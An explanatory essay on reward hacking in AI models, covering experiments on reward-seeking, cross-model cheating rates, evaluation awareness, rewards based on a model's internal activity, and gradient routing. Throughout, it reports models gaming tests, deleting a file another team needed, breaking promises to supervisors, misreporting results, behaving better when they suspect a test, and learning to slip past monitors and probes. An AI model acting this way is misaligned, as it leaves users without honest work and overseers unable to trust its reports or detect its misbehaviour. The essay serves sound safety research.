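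Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but not in programming. Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, reasoning that a model that cheats with permission isn't practising disobedience. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, whose study is described next, point out that this helps only partly.

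### Does the grader's opinion become the goal?

A model that does good work because it wants to help and one that does it because the grader rewards it behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. One way to tell them apart is to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model can be reward-seeking without tampering with anything.

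The team studied four stages, or checkpoints, of a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve o3's abilities, with no safety training. They changed a checkpoint's beliefs about what the grader rewards by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They didn't simply state this information in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test.

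A model taught that graders like loops may start writing loops in its programs only because it has concluded that users like them too. So the documents always give the grader and someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style and the leadership another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

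In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise. In each column, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
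| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high at the late one. The 9% is less reassuring than it looks, because these models kept their promise when the grader rewarded honesty and their developers supposedly didn't want it. A second test that pressured the model to falsify a report produced the same pattern.

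The late checkpoint's behaviour changed comparatively little on conflicts between users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. If it had just become better at absorbing documents, it should have responded more strongly to those conflicts too. Another possibility is that the documents taught the behaviour directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that text merely discussing a model's tendency to cheat can raise or lower that tendency. Højmark's team tried to avoid this by describing only what people and graders prefer, never what models do.

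They also checked the method on models whose aims they had set, by training versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, the leadership or users. The method reliably identified the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. It identified the version trained to please users on simple programming problems, but on three other sets of tasks that version leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models to cheat. In those versions, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

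The behaviour of the o3 checkpoints bears on the dispute between Turner and Cohen about whether training on reward makes reward the goal. Nobody had told them to maximise reward, but they came to act more on what they predicted would earn it. In one cherry-picked case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the checkpoint answered 4.

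The results don't show that these models are the kind of agent Cohen's argument describes. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. The models were unfinished versions without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Both early and late checkpoints looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs on some tests, but reading the grader doesn't alter it, and the promise test offered no way to set the score directly. A model might also follow the grader for reasons other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the task at hand. For instance, a model might want to be the version that training preserves. Such a model could behave just like a reward-seeker in these tests but differently if tampering would get it retrained.

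### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and, for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models, from InternetUA.

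| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven best of the 20 models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures don't measure reward tampering alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer together with overstepping limits and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is serious misconduct but doesn't interfere with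 the reward process.

Rates were much higher in some other recent tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports results for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. Instructions against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Much of this cheating is gaming, and the effect of the instructions suggests that some models cheat partly because nobody has clearly ruled it out.

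Other agents' behavior can also affect whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions and knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The difference persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. A model's low cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a team.

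Misbehavior is harder to measure in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because the collection leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

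### Does less cheating mean different aims?

A model may cheat less because a developer has changed what it tries to achieve, or because it cheats only when it thinks nobody is checking. Results for Claude Fable 5.2 show why these explanations are hard to tell apart. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and tentative study, tested the model in an environment built to tempt it with a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

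If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspects a test without the extra line, its rate when it suspects nothing must be higher than 34%. Let q be the share of those runs in which it is suspicious, and suppose that suspicion has the same effect as being told. The rate c in unsuspicious runs then satisfies

34 = 7q + c(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, c is 61%, slightly more than Fable 5.1's rate, but this is only an illustration because nobody knows q. The drop could also have an innocent explanation. A sentence about measuring behaviour implies that how the agent works matters as much as the result, so a model that sincerely wanted to follow instructions might also become more careful.

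Peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a larger set of tempting environments, compared with 30% for Opus 5.5. But in some runs it misreported numbers in its own solution, which made the cheating harder to spot. It also exploited a flaw in one task that hadn't been designed as a trap. Its improvement may therefore be greatest where a temptation is easiest to recognise as a test.

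The evidence on OpenAI's models is similarly mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The tasks came from real work, so they may look less like a test than artificial scenarios do. However, Sol was a high baseline. The testing organisation METR had detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated the same way. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what can be concluded from its alignment results. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models and can keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning.

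Researchers can look inside a model for evidence that its behaviour doesn't provide. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. At least part of its success therefore depended on tracking the grader, which isn't necessarily cheating.

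Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training a model not to cheat might only teach it what graders now reward, without changing its preferences. Their method could test whether this has happened in the newest models by persuading them that graders reward shortcuts that users don't want. If the models cheat less because they now care about doing the task properly, this belief should change their behavior very little. If they behave well because they expect honesty to score better, they should start cheating again.

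## Can a reward computation safely read the agent's own beliefs?

A grader that checks only what a model does can't distinguish a model that values honesty from one that is honest because it expects to be checked. Designers could try to address this with an internals-based reward, which depends partly on the agent's internal activity, such as what it believes or why it chose an action. For example, they could reward a cleaning robot based on its own estimate of how much dirt there is.

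Some goals call for a reward that reads the agent's beliefs, even when there is no reward tampering. Someone who gets a text message saying that a friend abroad has broken a leg feels bad, although their senses register only a few words on a screen. The same words in a novel would matter much less, and the person would be just as upset to work out from other clues that the friend was hurt, so the feeling depends on what the person believes. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, concludes that the brain's inborn reward function must respond to particular activity inside the learned world model. An artificial agent whose reward depended only on raw sensor readings could at most care about suffering in front of its cameras.

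### What do rewards for behaviour teach?

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, including reward models that score a chatbot's text. He argues that they will eventually teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught rather than to follow rules. A penalty for lying arrives only when someone detects the lie, so it is equally a penalty for getting caught. A profitable lie that nobody notices earns a reward, which is consistent with the rule "don't get caught lying" but not with "don't lie".

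Suppose a lie earns 2 points and getting caught loses 10. If p is the probability of getting caught, lying is worth 2 − 10p points on average. An agent that can't tell risky lies from safe ones, and gets caught half the time, loses an average of 3 points per lie and should stop lying. But if the agent learns which half of its opportunities carry a 90% risk and which half carry a 10% risk, it can expect −7 points from the first kind and +1 from the second, so it will lie only when it is unlikely to be caught.

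Byrnes argues that training won't necessarily favour the simpler rule of never lying, because game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by staging opportunities to misbehave and punishing agents that take them. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and will walk out if the guards disappear.

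A commenter objected that overseers only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that training rewards what an agent did over a limited period, so it shouldn't encourage schemes whose benefits come much later. Byrnes answered that people's plans can extend far beyond the experience that trained them, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't show that any particular training method will produce an agent with such long-term aims.

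### Two designs that score beliefs

In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposed an agent that imagines a sequence of actions and uses its world model to predict the states that would follow. A hardwired module, the "intrinsic cost", scores these states, and the agent looks for actions that keep the total cost low. The intrinsic cost acts as a reward function with the sign reversed, but its input is a learned description of the world instead of a camera reading.

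LeCun has kept the main idea. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls the later version "Objective-Driven AI" and lists among its aims that systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He has since left Meta to continue the research at a new company, AMI Labs (Fortune, 2025). In a statement reposted by Conffab, the company describes agents that use world models to plan "subject to safety guardrails". In a 2026 lecture, LeCun presented world models as crucial for AI systems that can act safely (Brown University, 2026).

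Byrnes discusses the 2022 version in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem about what to put in the intrinsic cost.

An engineer can write a cost function for a low battery because a meter measures the charge. A cost function for human suffering has to respond to whatever activity in the world model represents suffering, and the engineer can't specify that activity in advance, for the same reason that genes can't wire a mouse's escape response to its visual cortex. A guardrail that forbids plans predicted to hurt people would have the same problem. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might address his criticisms.

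Byrnes's own design, modelled on his theory of the brain, puts learned predictors called Thought Assessors between the world model and the hardwired reward function. He suggests that people have inborn circuits that detect other humans from cues such as faces, voices and soft touch. Assessors that learn from those encounters can later respond to just the thought of a friend. When a text message leads someone to believe that the friend is in pain, the assessors convert this belief into a form the hardwired circuit can use, and the circuit produces a negative reward.

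*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls this "Sympathy Reward". Designers wouldn't have to copy the human version exactly. For example, people can also enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Byrnes thinks designers might remove that response by permanently fixing the "friend or enemy" setting at "friend".

The assessors could still generalise badly. If they responded to too few things, the agent might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. If they responded to too many, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. An accurate reading also doesn't guarantee a good goal. An agent that cared only about people feeling pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes would therefore add "Approval Reward", which people get from thinking that someone they like or admire approves of them. He believes it leads people to take pride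 in being honest and helpful. He finds the combined effect of the two drives even harder to predict than the effect of either alone.

### How training can hide a thought

One simple way to read a neural network's internal activity is a linear probe, which multiplies the activity of many artificial neurons by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the sum tends to be high when a model is lying, developers could subtract it from the model's reward. The model could then raise its reward by lying less, or by representing its lies in a way that the probe doesn't detect. The hidden lies would still bring whatever advantage lying had before.

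Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on a reading of how the model produced it, because they need that reading to detect misbehavior. After training against the probe, a low score may mean that the model is honest or that the probe has stopped working. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models trained against a monitor learned to misbehave in ways that it missed.

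Damaging the tools that inspect a model's internal activity would also do more harm now than a few years ago. Researchers can often follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it down before answering, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If this continues, tools that inspect internal activity directly will become even more important for catching misbehaviour.

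Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models. He would make an exception only if researchers understood a model well enough to detect any bad thought it had, which he considers unlikely.

### Training beliefs and wants separately

His defence of the brain-like design rests on an everyday distinction. People can expect rain without wanting it, or want to win a lottery without expecting to. Byrnes holds that the brain stores beliefs and wants in different places and trains them in different ways:

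1. Prediction errors train the world model. If someone expects a friend to be well and then finds out that the friend is ill, the belief changes.
2. The hardwired reward function, with the help of the assessors, responds to the belief and produces a reward.
3. The reward trains the value function, which determines what the person wants and which plans appeal to them.
4. The reward does not directly train the world model, so it doesn't push the belief into a form that the reward function can't read.

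As he puts it, "The loop doesn't close." He offers a deliberately simplified model in which wants are a weighted sum of beliefs:

V = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each b is the strength of one belief contained in a thought or plan, and each w is a learned weight that makes the thought more or less appealing. If a thought contains the belief that a friend is suffering, with b = 0.9 and w = −5, that belief contributes −4.5. Reward can change w but not b, which changes only with evidence. Language models have no comparable division, because training them on reward can alter the same parameters that produce their beliefs.

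The robot with the camera earned 19 points by covering the lens when the picture set its reward, but only 1.9 when its belief did, because it still put the probability of a clean room at 0.1. Cleaning earned 15 either way. If reward also trains the belief, the estimate can rise while the lens is covered, because a higher estimate brings more reward at each of the 19 remaining steps and no new picture contradicts it. If each round of training raises the estimate by 0.1, covering the lens overtakes cleaning after seven rounds, when it earns 19 × 0.8 = 15.2. After nine rounds the robot is certain that the room is clean, and covering the lens earns 19 again. If only prediction errors train the belief, the estimate stays at 0.1 and cleaning remains the better plan.

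LeCun's architecture would also meet this condition if its world model learned only from sensory data and the cost was used only to choose actions. But if its planner compares thousands of imagined plans, some will look good only because the world model has mispredicted their results, and the planner may choose one of them. In the same way, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that a reward model overrates.

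It is uncertain whether the brain works this way. The story of the friend's broken leg shows that feelings can follow beliefs about distant events, but not how the brain produces those feelings. One reader of Byrnes's post could imagine a brain rewarding itself for moving an object, since the object's position should be easy to read from a mental model of space. The same reader doubted that anything similar exists for caring about other minds.

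### How a thought can still escape

Even if reward never trains an agent's beliefs, it can affect them indirectly, because what the agent wants influences what it looks at and thinks about, as in motivated reasoning. A robot that loses reward whenever it believes a floor is dirty might learn not to look under the sofa. Its world model would then lack evidence of any dirt there, even though nothing had tampered with the model's training.

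The connection between a belief and a want can also weaken while the belief stays accurate. Someone may know that a colleague is angry but have learned to think about it in a way that no longer sets off the usual unpleasant reaction. Byrnes argued that the usefulness of an accurate model of other people's feelings protects only the model's accuracy, and that the reward function could still lose access to the information in it. He was replying to a commenter who had suggested that this usefulness might make the human system robust.

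On 13 February 2026 he added a correction to the post. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the agent can already think of two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that happens not to. Prediction errors give the agent no reason to favour the plan that doesn't trigger the probe. But if the agent tries that plan by chance and is rewarded, it will become more likely to repeat the plan.

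This could happen quickly. Suppose an honest answer earns 6 points, a successful deception earns 10, and triggering the probe subtracts 20. A deception that triggers the probe totals −10, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the estimated value of a deception that escapes the probe starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards 10 each time, it rises to 3, then 5.1, then 6.57. After three undetected attempts, the agent prefers deception to honesty. A plan that escapes the probe only some of the time might also earn enough for the agent to keep it and gradually improve it.

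Byrnes still considers this much less dangerous than the language-model case. Reward can select a thought that already escapes the probe, but it can't directly reshape the world model to create one. This gives less protection if a capable agent would come up with many such thoughts anyway. An agent with a rich world model has many ways to think about the same plan, so it may easily happen on one that the probe misses.

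Another commenter thought that Byrnes's argument about getting caught applies to any imperfect reward based on an agent's internal activity. If a reward depends on an internal sign of sincerity, an agent can learn to produce that sign without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity rewards, which an agent gets for learning something new or surprising, already depend on internal activity, and he thinks an agent trained on one could still turn to scheming.

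The strength of this objection depends on how much control an agent has over the activity that the reward function reads. An agent that could produce the sign of sincerity at will could easily cheat. A belief that also guides the agent's actions would be harder to fake, because a robot that convinced itself that a dirty floor was clean would plan badly. But people seem to have some control even over beliefs. When experimenters told volunteers to expect less pain, the volunteers reported feeling less.

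### Should learned reactions keep changing?

A further problem is that the assessors are learned, so they need examples of what counts as suffering, honesty and so on. Designers must decide whether to keep supplying examples once the agent is capable. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

An assessor for honesty could learn from people's judgements of whether the agent has been honest. If it keeps learning, the agent may eventually find ways of misleading people that they can't recognise. People will label these as honest, and the assessor will learn to do the same. If the assessor stops learning, it keeps the good judgement it had, but the agent's world model goes on changing. Thoughts that the assessor once recognised as honest may come to mean something else, or the agent may develop new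 concepts that the assessor has never learned to judge. Byrnes thinks that philosophical reflection alone, without new technology, could severely change an agent's concepts.

Neither option seems acceptable to him, and he describes going back and forth between them. He now leans towards continued learning, partly because people's own reactions keep changing in this way. He also hopes that an agent that already has good values would take care to preserve them, much as someone who values sobriety might stay away from bars. That hope depends on the values being good before the labels start to go wrong. Byrnes also notes that halting learning tends to produce phobias and risk aversion. This fits the evidence that avoiding a cue can preserve a fear reaction long after the danger has gone.

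### Can neural networks keep the two kinds of learning apart?

Byrnes's defence is of little use to AI developers unless they can build the separation into their neural networks. A commenter on his post suggested a technique called gradient routing. Training normally adjusts all of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that particular data affect only a chosen part of the network. Developers could in principle let a reward based on internal readings change only the parameters responsible for wants. The commenter pointed out that nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

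Gradient routing has had some success in other uses. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used it to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off, depending on how much they trust a user.

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues applied gradient routing to reward hacking. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), uses a monitor to decide which part of a network learns from each attempt. It adds two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one meant to learn the task and the other to absorb cheating. Attempts the monitor flags train only the cheating set, with changes twice as large, while all other attempts train both sets. After training, the developers remove the cheating set. The monitor never affects the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward.

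In the main test, an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, played an arithmetic game. It had to combine a list of whole numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned a solution and a short program to test it, and got full reward if the solution passed. The model could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass, by deleting the check that it had used each number only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind.

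| Training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | Most attempts, by writing a trivial test |
| Reward with a penalty for detected cheating | About 26%, by deleting the check |
| Both new sets of neurons trained on every attempt, then one removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT, with the cheating set removed | Close to zero |

The second row is the outcome Yudkowsky's argument predicts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating and might have concluded that the penalty had worked. The third row shows that removing some neurons isn't enough by itself. In a version of the game that didn't allow cheating, the model with GRAFT also solved the arithmetic problems about 16 percentage points more often than before training.

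Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for padding its answer with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed", so when the team penalised detected padding, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, the model cheated less with GRAFT than with any other method the team tried.

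In a third experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt later told the model to cheat, the GRAFT version never did so on 99 new tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. A version trained only on honest examples did no better than the untrained model. Without the prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and the comparison was less clear. The team trained just one model per method, so chance could account for some of the differences.

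It isn't clear why GRAFT also suppresses cheating that the monitor misses. In the arithmetic game, the model may have had no reason to look for other tricks, since writing a trivial test already earned full reward. If so, the method might work less well where an undetected trick earns more reward than a detected one. Lack of exploration can't explain the result with recorded attempts, because the model had no opportunity to explore in that experiment. The neurons that learn from detected cheating may also take up most of what the model learns from similar undetected cheating, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

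GRAFT can also remove useful skills along with the cheating. To prevent this, the team usually trained the model at intervals without its cheating neurons. When they skipped this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six simple environments, though skipping it made no significant difference in the arithmetic game. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they tested only small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules, whereas developers of large models would probably use another language model as the judge. The team also deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

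This is partial evidence for Byrnes's proposal. It shows that different parts of one network can learn from different signals, and that a monitor can be useful without affecting the reward. But GRAFT separates cheating from honest work, not beliefs from wants, and its monitors examined the model's output rather than its internal activity. No result so far shows that a language model's beliefs can stay readable while a reward based on them changes what the model wants.

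### Should researchers train on internal activity at all?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should at least test what happens when training uses a model's internal activity. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Experiments are needed to tell whether this pressure does more harm when applied to internal activity than to outputs. Some goals may also be much easier to specify using internal activity, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

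The risk depends on how the probe is used in training. If developers let the training algorithm work backwards through the probe, it can calculate which internal changes would lower the score. If they only add the probe's score to the reward, training has to find such changes by trial and error. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. A new probe may still be able to read a model trained against one fixed probe, but constant retraining could lead the model to stop representing the information in any form that probes can read.

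Nanda also doubts that a probe always has to be impossible to fool. If a model can earn its reward either by cheating or by doing the task properly, the probe only has to make cheating harder to learn. This lower standard offers little help when a task is so difficult that cheating is the only way to succeed.

Several commenters objected that internal activity can't serve as an independent test of whether training has worked if developers have already trained on it. One feared that companies would adopt any technique that seemed to cure reward hacking unless somebody else proved that it made models hide their thoughts. This commenter thought companies should have to show that a technique is safe before using it. Nanda replied that spoiling one probe wouldn't necessarily spoil every other tool, and that it wasn't yet settled whether interpretability was useful for testing models anyway. The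 second reply has become weaker since then, because by December 2026 Lindsey was describing interpretability as necessary for everyday safety work, including catching misbehaviour as it happens.

An experiment could test Byrnes's idea. Researchers would train two copies of a model with the same probe-based reward, letting the reward change every parameter in one copy but only a small added section in the other. They would then train new probes on both copies and compare how well they detect deception. If keeping reward away from beliefs protects them, the new probes should work much better on the second copy. They would also need to check how often each copy deceived people, because the second could have readable beliefs and still have learned to prefer a deceptive plan that the original probe missed.
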